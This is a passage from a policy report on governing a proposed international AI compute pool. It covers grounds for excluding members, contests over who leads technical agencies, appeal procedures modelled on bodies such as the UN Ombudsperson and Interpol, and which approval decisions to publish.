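A closed list of grounds for cutting off access would reduce members' fear of losing it over disputes unrelated to AI. The list could include banned training runs, hidden chips and refusal to admit inspectors, and leave out wars, debts and trade disputes. Members might still object to providing compute to a government that was bombing them. In that case, the approval body could refuse that government's military workloads and leave the country's universities connected.

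The list would also have to bind the countries that host the chips. Swift follows EU law and Microsoft follows American law, whatever their customers agree among themselves. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed how quickly a host government can cut off foreign users. Host governments would need to give up that power in the treaty and in their own law. The United States would probably resist doing so.

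A supermajority makes it harder for a few members to exclude a rival, provided the accused country can't vote. The rule for restoring access matters just as much. Forethought's plan requires two thirds of the votes to decide whether a country is in good standing, so the United States could block an excluded country's return. If exclusions instead lapsed after, say, six months unless two thirds voted to renew them, the members that wanted to continue an exclusion would have to win the vote.

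Giving long notice before cutting off access could be dangerous with AI. It worked for CERN because nobody could do much harm with a particle accelerator during the notice period. In 30 days, a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half speed could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 100 times the limit in MIRI's drafts. The approval body should therefore be able to stop large training runs immediately, while inference on older models continues through a notice period.

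Hospitals, emergency services and water companies should keep their access even when their country is cut off. The IAEA's cuts to aid to Iran are a useful precedent, since most projects continued and officials screened the doubtful ones individually. MIRI's November draft includes an instruction for members to minimise harm to essential services "wherever practical", but only in the article on sabotage and military action. A stronger rule would name protected users in advance and assign them chips with connections too slow for large training runs. It should also protect the companies that serve these users from penalties, since those companies may otherwise withdraw.

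Excluded users should also be able to take their data and code with them, but letting them export a dangerous finished model would defeat the purpose. The body could release models below an agreed limit and hold the rest in secure storage until the dispute ended. But the right to export is less useful for compute than for email. The prosecutor found another email provider, while a university that has all its data but no chips still can't train its model.

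### Can a safety agreement work without exclusion?

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so an agreement has to restrain countries that break the rules or refuse to join. In their draft, trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans normally come before sabotage or military strikes. Without those steps, members would have few options between a formal complaint and an attack. Selling chips to a country that rejects inspection would also give it the means to do what the agreement forbids.

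Cutting off a country's access can fail as a sanction. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. Denying access to chips may work better against a frontier AI project, which needs many thousands of them from a few suppliers, but only until the excluded country can make enough of its own.

This is a strong case for withholding chips from countries that won't accept inspection. It doesn't support excluding a country for unrelated conduct, and in some ways it is a reason not to. CERN could end its work with Russian institutes without making anyone less safe. But if an AI agreement expelled a country over a war, inspectors could no longer monitor its remaining chips at a time when its government had more reason to use them for weapons.

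## Great-power contests over the leadership of technical bodies

When a council votes on whether a country has broken an agreement, its members usually rely on a report by the agency's staff. So the largest governments compete hard over who runs these agencies, even little-known ones.

### What a head can do without a vote

Suppose a council will vote on an exemption for the university's protein model. The review period begins only when the staff decide that the application is complete. They then choose the reviewers, summarise the reviews for diplomats who may read nothing else, and word the question for the vote. They could describe the same job as "a medical research project" or "a training run above the safety limit", and the choice might well change the result. If a rival laboratory applied on the same day, the staff could put the university a month behind with one request for more documents,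 without anyone refusing its application.

What the IAEA publishes can depend on who leads it. In 2009 its Egyptian head, Mohamed ElBaradei, declined to publish a staff analysis of suspected nuclear weapons research in Iran. Yukiya Amano of Japan narrowly won the election to succeed him. According to a leaked US cable, Amano told American diplomats he was on their side on the main strategic questions, including senior appointments and Iran. In November 2011 he published a detailed analysis of the suspected weapons work, and Western governments used it to argue for tougher sanctions. The agency had gathered more evidence by then, so the change of head may not fully explain the decision to publish.

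Staff also act on matters that never reach a vote. In 2012 it emerged that the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, had sent computers to North Korea and Iran as routine technical aid. Independent reviewers strongly criticised the shipments, although the UN committee on North Korean sanctions found no violation.

### WIPO in 2020

WIPO receives international patent applications months before it publishes them, so its head oversees a large store of commercial secrets. The Associated Press (2020) reported that the 2020 election for the post became part of a dispute between the United States and China over the alleged theft of American technology. China's candidate was Wang Binying, a deputy head of WIPO who had worked there for 28 years. Chinese nationals already led four of the 15 UN specialised agencies. IPWatchdog (2020) reported that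 the United States strongly opposed her and had appointed a special envoy, Mark Lambert, to counter Chinese influence at the UN.

A committee of 83 member states chose the nominee for WIPO director general. WIPO (2020) lists six candidates. Kazakhstan's withdrew before the vote, Peru's came last in the first round, and Colombia's and Ghana's then withdrew. In the second round, Daren Tang of Singapore, who had led the first with 37 votes, beat China's Wang Binying by 55 to 28. *Singaporean nominated as IP body chief* (Zhang, 2020) reports that China's ambassador in Geneva congratulated him.

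Tang kept Wang as one of his deputies and put an American, Lisa Jorgenson, in charge of patents, so both powers had a national in WIPO's senior leadership. In 2026 only Haiti nominated a candidate against him, and he won a second term that runs until 2032, according to WIPO's *Election of the Director General in 2026* (2026).

### The International Telecommunication Union in 2022 and 2026

Houlin Zhao of China headed the ITU, which keeps the register of satellite frequencies, from 2015 to 2022. Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States and Rashid Ismailov of Russia competed to succeed him. Domain Incite, in *ICANN dodges bullet as American elected to ITU top job*, expected Ismailov to push for the ITU to take over the functions of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names and addresses.

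Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, and The Financial Express (2022) described the election as a test of how many countries still sided with Moscow. The margin is therefore weak evidence of what governments thought about the internet. In the previous contested race, in 2006, Mali's candidate beat Germany's by only 95 to 60, according to The Record's *US candidate defeats Russian rival to head UN tech agency* (2022).

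Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for a second term as head of the ITU at the November 2026 conference in Doha and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Candidates competed instead for the posts below hers. The race for deputy went to a third round (The Peninsula, *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy's election heads to third round*, 2026), and Adel Darwish of Bahrain eventually won. Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as head of the development bureau. Candidates from Japan and France won the other two posts.

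Africa has more than a quarter of the ITU's member states but now holds none of its five top posts, and Russia won none either. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) welcomes the result as good for an open internet. She is a former US official who managed the end of American oversight of ICANN, and an African delegate might judge the result differently. China and the United States both won seats on the ITU's 48-member Council and on its Radio Regulations Board, whose 12 members interpret the radio treaty and settle disputes over frequencies. For a satellite company in such a dispute, who sits on that board may matter more than the secretary-general's nationality.

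### Does an official's nationality change decisions?

The best estimate of how much a country gains when one of its nationals holds a key post comes from the European Union. Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider studied the commissioners for agriculture, who controlled the largest fund in the EU budget. When a country supplied the commissioner, its share of the whole budget rose by about one percentage point, or €850 million a year. Countries' shares weren't already rising before their nationals took over, so the result probably doesn't just reflect governments with a lot to gain from farm spending trying hardest to get the post.

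Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker found a similar advantage for countries on the World Bank's board. Developing countries with a seat got roughly twice as much from the Bank's main lending arm, a gain of about $60 million. They thought boardroom relationships were a more likely cause than voting power. They found no significant effect on lending to the poorest countries. Growing involvement in the Bank may also lead a country both to win a seat and to borrow more.

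Valentin Lang and Andrea Presbitero studied a decision closer to workload approval. The World Bank and the IMF use fixed formulas to rate the risk that a poor country won't be able to repay its debts, but staff can override the result. Lang and Presbitero examined every rating from December 2006 to January 2015 and found that staff were more likely to improve the ratings of countries politically aligned with the institutions' largest shareholders, especially when the formula's result was close to the boundary between two ratings. They measured political alignment, not the nationality of the staff, so the bias could arise under a head from any country.

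Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found that judges at the International Court of Justice voted for their home state about 90% of the time when it was a party. One explanation is loyalty, and another is that governments nominate lawyers who already share their view of the law.

None of these studies measures what happens when an American or a Chinese official takes over a technical agency. There are too few cases, since the ITU has had only about a dozen heads since the Second World War, and other things change at the same time. For example, Taiwan's relations with Beijing explain its invitations to agency assemblies better than the nationality of the agencies' heads does. The aviation agency ICAO invited Taiwan to its assembly in 2013 but not in 2016, a year after a Chinese official became its secretary-general. But Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's assembly every year from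 2009 to 2016 under Margaret Chan, whom Beijing had nominated. It lost its invitation in 2017, after its relations with Beijing worsened, and did not regain it under her Ethiopian successor.

Zhao's years at the ITU also suggest a limit to a head's influence. While he was in office, Chinese organisations led by Huawei proposed New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, but ITU members never adopted it. A head seems to have less influence over a prominent proposal that members study and vote on than over small decisions that few people notice, and approving workloads would involve many small decisions.

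### The AI bodies now forming

| Initiative | Taking part | Notable absentee | Role in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, including China, Russia and Brazil | United States | Possibly matching suppliers with users |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | All UN members in the dialogue, 40 experts on the panel | None | Discussion and evidence |
| September 2026 call | About 20 countries, including Germany and Canada | United States | None yet |
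| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | China | Securing chip supplies and tracking shipments |

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has the most complete legal text. Magliveras, a professor of international law, explains its agreement article by article (2026). The agreement creates a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. WAICO may work only on civilian AI. Its functions include building members' AI skills, aligning technical standards and running a platform that matches supply with demand.

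Each Council decision needs a quorum of two thirds of the members. If they try and fail to reach consensus, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could be enough. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so three countries could make the early decisions about rules and staff before the others join. China was the first to ratify, according to its foreign ministry (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 9 November 2026).

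China argues that WAICO is needed to serve countries with little AI of their own. President Xi called it an answer to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The concentration of AI chips in the United States supports this argument.

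But WAICO could reproduce that inequality with China on top. China proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters in Shanghai, while most other members have limited AI capabilities. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) leaves open whether members will shape WAICO's standards or simply adopt China's. Companies and individuals may fund WAICO if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort its aims. A Chinese chipmaker could therefore fund WAICO while also being a supplier on the matching platform.

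The United States has kept its distance from the global bodies. It strongly objected when the UN General Assembly approved the scientific panel in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The White House adviser it sent to the UN dialogue in July spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. It also stayed out of the September call for a global oversight body. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, notes that the call resembles an earlier proposal by Anthropic.

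Washington has put more effort into Pax Silica, a partnership it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Its members plan a system that would record where chips came from and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. Such records could help an approval body find undeclared clusters, but they wouldn't show what anyone runs on the chips. The partnership could become the basis for the kind of coalition without China that Belfield and Forethought propose, though its members have no agreement to share compute.

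None of the four initiatives would approve workloads. WAICO's Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could perhaps start brokering computing time without a new treaty, but forbidding a member's training run would go far beyond its listed functions. The September call mentions standards and verification, which are closer to a safety role, but the countries behind it own few of the chips a safety body would need to supervise.

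### Choosing a head whom rivals can accept

If the top job rotated among the UN's five regional groups in four-year terms, each region would hold it once every 20 years. Few governments would trust a promise about who will control AI in 2046. Rotation is more useful for less powerful posts, such as the chairs of review panels, which could change every few months.

A single fixed term removes the head's temptation to please large members before a re-election. Six or seven years would give the head time to learn the job. The head would still need work afterwards, though, and might favor a government or AI company that could offer it. A good pension and a ban of several years on working for applicants would reduce that risk.

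Geographic quotas for staff prevent one country from filling a whole office. They also give governments a reason to treat certain posts as their property. The UN Charter is meant to balance these effects by putting competence and integrity first in hiring while also calling for staff from as many regions as possible. An approval body could apply quotas to each review team as well as to the total staff, so that Americans, for example, couldn't fill the safety office even if they stayed within their overall quota.

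In 1960, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with three officials, representing the West, the Soviet bloc and neutral countries, each of whom could block the others. Most members rejected the idea because it would have paralysed the office. A compute pool with American and Chinese co-heads would have the same problem on every disputed application. Some international agreements already use a less drastic rule, which requires the deputy to have a different nationality from the head. The deputy can then see what the head is doing but cannot stop routine work.

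Open recruitment makes it harder to appoint someone unqualified, but it doesn't offset unequal voting power. The World Bank adopted an open, merit-based process in 2011. The next year, candidates from Nigeria and Colombia ran against an American, who won. Every president since has also been the US government's nominee.

The best combination is probably open recruitment for a single term, with a deputy from a different bloc. But limiting the head's discretion would help more than any rule about nationality. Choosing reviewers at random and setting fixed deadlines would remove much of the advantage of controlling the office, and the debt ratings suggest that officials should have to justify overriding a formula.

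### Two pools, two approval bodies

If Washington and Beijing can't agree on a head, they may each build a pool. Suppose both pools are considering a risky training run. A pool that goes ahead alone gains an advantage worth 10, and its rival loses 10. If both go ahead, the advantages cancel out. Each run also carries a risk of an accident, with an expected loss of 6 for each pool.

| Result for A, then B | B refuses | B allows |
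|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −16, 4 |
| A allows | 4, −16 | −12, −12 |

Whatever B does, A is better off allowing its run, and the same is true for B. Both end up at −12, although each could have had 0. In this example, neither approval body would refuse a run unless the expected loss from an accident rose above 10. Treating all progress as a gain at the rival's expense overstates the pressure on reviewers, but that pressure would be real even if both bodies were honest and competent.

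A developer could also split a forbidden training run between two pools, training a model up to the limit in one and continuing in the other, unless the two bodies exchanged records. At a minimum, the two bodies would need a common limit, a shared register of refusals and inspectors in each other's data centres. These are most of the things that a single treaty would have to provide, but two separate bodies could agree on them without deciding who leads.

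Some countries may join both sides. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO and joined Pax Silica in June 2026. Kazakhstan could help the two bodies share information, or a company there could submit to one pool a workload that the other had refused.

For allocation, competition between pools is much less dangerous and may even be useful. A protein laboratory that gets no time from one pool could apply to the other, and an official who favoured certain applicants would have less power over the rest.

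## Appeals against international bodies

A laboratory refused by one pool might try another, but if only one pool exists, the laboratory has to get the decision changed. National courts will seldom help, because most international organisations have immunity, which stops courts from hearing claims against them. Immunity is sensible because without it, a judge in the host country could freeze an organisation's bank account or order it to favour a local firm. But it can leave people with no remedy. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. An American appeals court rejected the victims' lawsuit in 2016 because the UN was immune.

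International courts are usually closed to private applicants too. The International Court of Justice, for example, decides cases only between states, so a university cannot bring a case there.

An approval body would have its own reason to offer a fair hearing, since doing so may help it keep any immunity from lawsuits. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from a suit by two men who had worked for it in Germany, partly because they could have gone to the agency's own appeals board. The court doesn't always require this, and in 2013 it upheld the UN's immunity in a case about the Srebrenica massacre even though the victims' families had no alternative.

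### The dispute clauses in the AI drafts

MIRI's two drafts have almost identical clauses on disputes. A government worried about another's conduct notifies that government, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the first government can ask the Executive Council to judge it. Scher and colleagues adapted the clause from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They wanted a process fast enough that governments would wait for a ruling before using sabotage or force. The convention also encourages governments to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, which the AI drafts don't mention.

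The clause suits disputes about hidden data centres much better than disputes about refused applications. Under the November draft, Brazil could take up a Brazilian university's case, but it would struggle to show that the Chinese inspectors had broken any rule, because they need no reason to withhold approval. China would also be one of the Council's two judges, so a ruling against it would need its consent.

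The September draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lets governments appeal against excessive delay, but has no similar clause for refusals. A government that was refused might try the general dispute clause, but that clause covers complaints against other governments, and the agency is the one that issues refusals.

Both drafts give individuals more rights as informants than as applicants. A researcher who knows about a secret cluster can report it directly to the technical body, anonymously if necessary, and governments must protect the researcher from retaliation. Under the September draft, researchers can also ask the agency to clarify which research it restricts. But neither draft provides an independent hearing for a researcher whose training run is refused.

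### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Al-Qaida. UN members had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by regulation. Kadi received neither the evidence nor a hearing. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because the EU had violated his rights to property, a defence and judicial review.

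The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and froze his assets again. He won again in 2010, and the EU lost its final appeal in July 2013 because it couldn't support any of its allegations with evidence. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012.

The judges never claimed authority over the UN list itself. They could help Kadi only because the UN needed the EU to freeze his money. An approval body that owned its chips would not need outside help to enforce a refusal, since its staff could just not start the job. Courts would have more influence if the body supervised privately owned chips. A European company might run a refused workload on its own machines unless European law forbade it, and a judge could annul that law.

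The Kadi ruling put pressure on the Security Council, which created an Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list 15 months later. According to the United Nations, people and organisations on the list can apply directly for removal, without their government's support. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the applicant and makes a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee reject it or the full Security Council decides otherwise. A single government therefore can't keep someone on the list.

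By March 2025 the committee had decided 105 cases through this process and granted 72 of them (69%), according to Malanjum (2025), who was then the Ombudsperson. The success rate has fallen from 57 of the first 74 cases (United Nations, 2019) to 15 of the next 31, perhaps because the people with the strongest cases applied first.

In his *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, Malanjum (2024) explains that he considers whether there are grounds to list an applicant now. Someone who has left a terrorist group can therefore successfully apply to be removed from the list even if the committee was right to list them years earlier.

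The process is slow. Yassine Chekkouri's case reached the committee in June 2023, and he came off the list 14 months later. Collecting information took six months, the interview and report took four, and the committee took another four. If AI methods improved sixfold a year, a rival could match a refused training run after 14 months with about an eighth of the compute.

Governments control much of the evidence. The Ombudsperson has 22 standing arrangements for seeing classified material, but in the two cases that ended in mid-2024, seven governments didn't reply to him. Since June 2024, applicants have received a redacted copy of his full report instead of a summary, though only after the decision.

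The office also depends on the UN for its staff and money. Malanjum complained that it still lacked full autonomy. During a UN cash shortage he couldn't travel to interview one applicant, and the committee had to extend the case by two months. He resigned effective October 2025, giving early notice so that the UN could appoint a successor without a gap. The office's mandate expires in June 2027 unless the Council renews it, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

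Most people under UN sanctions can't use the Ombudsperson, who handles only one list. People on the Yemen list apply for removal through a separate official called the Focal Point, according to the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting*. Powerful people may not need either official. In 2025 the Security Council itself removed Syria's transitional president and interior minister from the Al-Qaida list, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*.

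### Complaints against the World Bank

The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after an independent review found serious failures in the Bank's handling of a dam project on India's Narmada River. Two or more people who say a Bank project has harmed them can complain to the panel without their government's consent. The panel's three members investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies, but the Bank's board must authorise each investigation and decides what to do about the findings.

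In 1999 a campaign group complained to the World Bank's Inspection Panel about a plan to move about 58,000 poor farmers into a part of western China where Tibetans and Mongols lived. The panel found that the Bank had broken several of its own policies. When the Bank's board asked for more work on the project, China withdrew its loan request and said it would pay for the resettlement itself. The complaint changed what the Bank did but couldn't stop the project. A compute pool that was the only source of chips would have much more control over the outcome.

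The panel also shows that people other than applicants might need to appeal. If an approval body allowed a dangerous training run, people in a neighbouring country might want to challenge the decision.

In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, fishermen and farmers from Gujarat, India, tried going to court instead. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station there. In 2013 its internal watchdog found that the IFC had failed to supervise the project properly. The IFC did little about the findings, and in 2015 the fishermen and farmers sued it in Washington, saying the plant had damaged their water, land and fish stocks.

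In February 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that the 1945 law protecting international organisations gives them only the immunity that foreign governments have. People can sue foreign governments over some commercial activities in the United States. But the lower courts then dismissed the case again, because the harmful conduct had mostly taken place in India. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time in 2022, and the villagers received nothing.

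A company that was denied compute could face similar problems. If the pool sold computing time in Virginia, a court might treat a contract dispute as commercial, but refusing a training run for safety reasons looks more like regulation. The members could also give the pool full immunity in its founding treaty, as the UN's members did.

### Interpol's files and the empty appeals court

Interpol, the international police organisation, circulates red notices, which ask police around the world to find someone and hold them for possible extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids political cases. People can complain directly to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, whose decisions bind Interpol. The Commission has four months to answer a request to see a file and nine months to answer a request to delete one. The country that supplied the information can restrict what the person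 sees.

The BBC, citing leaked files, reported in January 2026 that at least 700 people wanted by Russia had complained and at least 400 of them got a notice or similar alert cancelled. This is good evidence that an independent reviewer will sometimes rule against a powerful member. People with strong cases are more likely to complain, so the figures don't mean that 57% of Russia's requests were improper.

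Even a quick deletion may come too late. Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, in November 2018 on a red notice requested by Bahrain. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him until February 2019. An approval body would likewise need to ensure that data centres and cloud companies acted on a successful appeal.

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had the strongest powers of all these reviewers. Only governments could bring cases, but its rulings bound them unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. But appointing its seven judges required consensus. The United States complained for years, under presidents of both parties, that the judges exceeded their authority and missed their 90-day deadline, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. By December 2019 only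 one judge remained, too few to hear a new appeal, and that judge's term ended a year later.

A government that loses a WTO case can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing, because the WTO's appeals court has no judges. The EU, China and other members created a substitute in 2020, but it binds only those that join, and the United States has not joined.

| Reviewer | Who may complain | Evidence the complainant sees | Binding force | Speed | How members can weaken it |
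|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU courts, Kadi | People affected by an EU measure | At first none, then a summary | Binds the EU, but not the UN | Almost 12 years after the first freeze | Governments appoint the judges |
| UN Ombudsperson | People and groups on one list | A redacted report, after the decision | Strong, unless all members object or the Council steps in | About 14 months | Limit the mandate, money or information |
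| Inspection Panel | Two or more people affected | The published report | None | Often more than a year | The board can refuse an investigation |
| US courts, *Jam* | People with a commercial claim linked to the United States | Documents the court orders released | Binding | Seven years, without a trial | Grant full immunity by treaty |
| Interpol's commission | People named in a file | Whatever the source country allows | Binds Interpol | Four or nine months | Restrict evidence, or ignore a deletion |
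| WTO Appellate Body | Governments | The other side's case | Binding unless every member objects | A 90-day target | One member can block appointments |

The WTO and Ombudsperson cases show the value of letting a decision stand unless all members reject it. They also show that this rule isn't enough if a member can stop the reviewer from working by withholding judges, money or evidence.

### A procedure for a refused workload

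An approval body should have to decide within 30 days and give the applicant written reasons, naming the rule, describing the danger and identifying any change that would make the workload acceptable. If it misses the deadline, the applicant should be able to appeal as if the body had refused. The application shouldn't be approved automatically, since a dangerous run could then start just because an office was busy.

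The applicant should be able to appeal directly, without a government's support. Three members of a standing panel of 15 could be drawn by lot to hear the case, excluding nationals of the applicant's country and of any country that objected. The panel would need AI researchers, biologists and security specialists as well as lawyers. Before taking office, members would need clearance to read secret material. Otherwise, a government could later remove an unwelcome reviewer by withdrawing cooperation.

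Members of the panel could serve one six-year term and stay on until their successors arrived. If the council couldn't agree on a new member within 60 days, an outside authority would choose one. The head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague already steps in when the parties to an arbitration can't agree on who should appoint their arbitrators. A budget fixed several years ahead would protect the panel from the kind of cash shortage that delayed the Ombudsperson.

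Secret evidence is harder to handle fairly. British immigration courts use *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearance who read the secret material and challenge it on the person's behalf. After reading it, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. The applicant should therefore be told at least enough of the allegation to answer it. If a government won't show its evidence even to the panel, the panel should disregard that evidence.

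The panel should only be able to enforce the rules. It could cancel a refusal, send the application to new reviewers, order conditional approval or restore lost computing time. It shouldn't be able to raise the FLOP limit. It also shouldn't be able to award a company its lost profits, because that might make officials afraid to refuse applications.

The United States and China would probably resist giving up their vetoes to such a panel. They might accept a version of the Ombudsperson's rule, in which a ruling stands unless both governments reject it within a week. An American objection would then fail if China accepted the panel's decision. Both governments might still insist on keeping their vetoes for the largest runs.

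The panel could be small. If the body received 2,000 applications a year, refused 200 and faced 100 appeals, and each appeal took three people five days, the work would total 1,500 working days a year, enough for about seven full-time people.

### One appeal from start to finish

Suppose the university applies for its five-day protein run of 10²³ FLOP. On day 30 the body refuses for two reasons. The training data includes proteins that could help someone design a toxin, and an intelligence service says a team member works for a military laboratory. The body gives the university the details of the first reason but describes the second only as a security concern about its staff.

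The university appeals on day 40. Three days later, one panel member makes an interim order. The run can't start, but the body must reserve an equal block of computing time for the following month, so that the university won't have to queue again if it wins.

At a closed hearing on day 55, a special advocate reads the intelligence report and finds that its latest evidence is four years old. The panel tells the university which researcher and laboratory the report names. The university produces employment records showing that the researcher left the laboratory three years ago. The intelligence service has nothing to contradict them, so the panel rejects that reason.

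The concern about toxins turns out to be justified. An independent biologist agrees with the body that 3% of the protein sequences could be dangerous, and the university admits it doesn't need them. On day 70 the panel orders the body to approve the run once inspectors confirm that the university has deleted those sequences. The run starts on day 80.

The appeal has added 50 days to a job that takes five. That delay may be tolerable for a university but damaging for a start-up. In small cases without secret evidence, one panel member could decide from the documents within ten days.

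### Appeals and urgent safety decisions

An approval body may need to stop a training run within minutes, faster than any panel can hold a hearing, but it can suspend the run first and hear the appeal afterwards. A short suspension usually destroys little work because the developer can resume from a saved checkpoint, whereas a final refusal can end the project.

A temporary pause needs less evidence than a final refusal. Suppose a month's pause costs a developer $100,000, a refusal costs $5 million, and a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage. If either decision would prevent the damage, a pause is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 10,000, and a refusal when it is above 1 in 200.

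This calculation is much less useful if the feared harm is human extinction, because almost any suspicion would then justify a permanent refusal. The panel would have to ask whether officials had a specific, testable reason to think this run was more dangerous than the ones they allowed.

MIRI's drafts allow open-ended pauses. A fairer rule would let a pause take effect immediately, but require reasons within three days and end the pause after 30 days unless the panel confirmed it. An appeal wouldn't lift the pause. The rule would need to be stricter for inference, since customers can lose an essential service as soon as the chips stop.

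A panel could also release a dangerous run by mistake. Suppose each of its three members has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous run and an 80% chance of correctly clearing a harmless one. If they judge independently, a majority would clear 2.8% of dangerous runs and 90% of harmless ones. Requiring all three to agree would cut those figures to 0.1% and 51%. Real panel members read the same file and may make the same mistakes, so the protection would be weaker. Still, unanimity makes sense when a serious danger is in dispute, and a majority is enough for a complaint about a missed deadline or a biased allocation.

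### People who never complain

Case records can't show how many people had a good complaint but never filed it. Malanjum thought many people on the Al-Qaida list didn't know they could apply, which might explain why he received so few applications. Others may lack a lawyer. Of the first 112 applications to the Ombudsperson, 64 came from people with legal help, but nobody knows how many others gave up because they couldn't find a lawyer.

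Some applicants may also choose not to appeal in order to keep officials' goodwill. A small number of appeals could therefore mean either that the body treats applicants fairly or that applicants are afraid to challenge it.

The panel could check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If there were 100 in a year and it found mistakes in five of the 20 it sampled, the best estimate would be about 25 mistakes in all. This would miss people who never applied because they expected a refusal, so the panel would also need to survey laboratories that had considered using the pool.

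## Publishing or withholding decisions

A refused applicant knows only its own case, but somebody has to compare many decisions to find out whether an approval body favours certain countries or companies. The body therefore has to choose which details of its decisions to publish and which to keep secret.

| Information | Who could use it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Rivals and journalists checking for favouritism | A company's plans, or the identity of a dissident |
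| Size of the workload | Researchers checking that limits apply equally | The scale of a coming product or a military project |
| Purpose | Other applicants, who learn which fields win support | A research idea before its inventors publish it |
| Decision | Governments comparing how countries fare | Bad news that moves a company's share price |
| Reasons | Later applicants, who can avoid the same mistake | The danger itself, if they explain how a model could design a toxin |
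| Reviewers' names | Anyone looking for conflicts of interest | Targets for lobbying, bribes or threats |
| Votes | Citizens checking what their government did | Which governments to put pressure on next time |
| Code, data and methods | Scientists checking the quality of the review | Trade secrets, personal records and dangerous techniques |

Leaving an award out of the published list doesn't always hide it. If a shared machine has 3,000 H100-equivalents and the published awards add up to 2,600, anyone can work out that up to 400 are running secret workloads.

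### Who sees what under the AI drafts

The articles on training and information in MIRI's two drafts don't require the approval body to publish its decisions. The two versions of these articles differ mainly in which governments may see an applicant's information.

Under the September draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the agency keeps information about a declared training run confidential unless it decides the run broke the treaty. It must then give every member enough information to judge the violation. This rule protects a laboratory's code from all its rivals equally. But a refused application isn't a violation, so the agency would not tell other governments about it. If it refused Brazilian laboratories twice as often as French ones, Brazil would know about its own refusals but couldn't compare them with France's.

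In the November draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body must pass everything it receives or produces to the United States and China, without filtering. Other members, which would be 58 countries in a coalition of 60, get sensitive information only if the council invites them to a discussion.

The United States and China trust each other so little that each would want its own analysts to check the evidence, and Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as one of the plan's risks. But the other members bear more of that risk. Two foreign governments could learn a Brazilian laboratory's new method before training starts, and either might pass it to a domestic competitor. Brazil would learn nothing about American or Chinese methods in return.

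The draft bars inspectors from taking data out of the training facility and lets the technical body review code on site without keeping a copy. It doesn't explain whether the two governments would then get the code or only a report about it. Its commentary also mentions a common rule among intelligence services that forbids passing on shared information without the original owner's permission. Negotiators could apply that rule to training reports and forbid both governments to share them with companies. That ban would be hard to enforce, since each government can block a finding against itself.

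### Inspectors, export officials and computing centres

Scher and colleagues point to the IAEA as a precedent for protecting secrets. Its standard agreement on nuclear inspections requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and staff face criminal penalties for leaks. The agreement also bars the IAEA from publishing what it learns, except for summaries that its Board and the country concerned agree to release. Each year the agency publishes general conclusions about which countries' nuclear material it could account for.

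That level of secrecy suits inspectors who compare a country's uranium stock with its declaration. It is less suitable for a body that chooses between competing applicants, because it would also hide favouritism.

American export licensing does involve such choices, and it is confidential. The law generally lets BIS withhold details of individual applications unless the Commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. BIS publishes totals instead. A congressional committee's report revealed how many H200 chips BIS had approved for China, but an international body would have no legislature to demand such figures.

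Computing programmes are much more open about successful applicants than about rejected ones. INCITE publishes each winning project's title, lead scientist, institution and computing time, and EuroHPC publishes similar lists, but neither publishes a list of rejected projects. Outsiders can therefore work out a country's share of the computing time awarded, but not whether it submitted a similar share of the good proposals.

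### Publishing drug rejections

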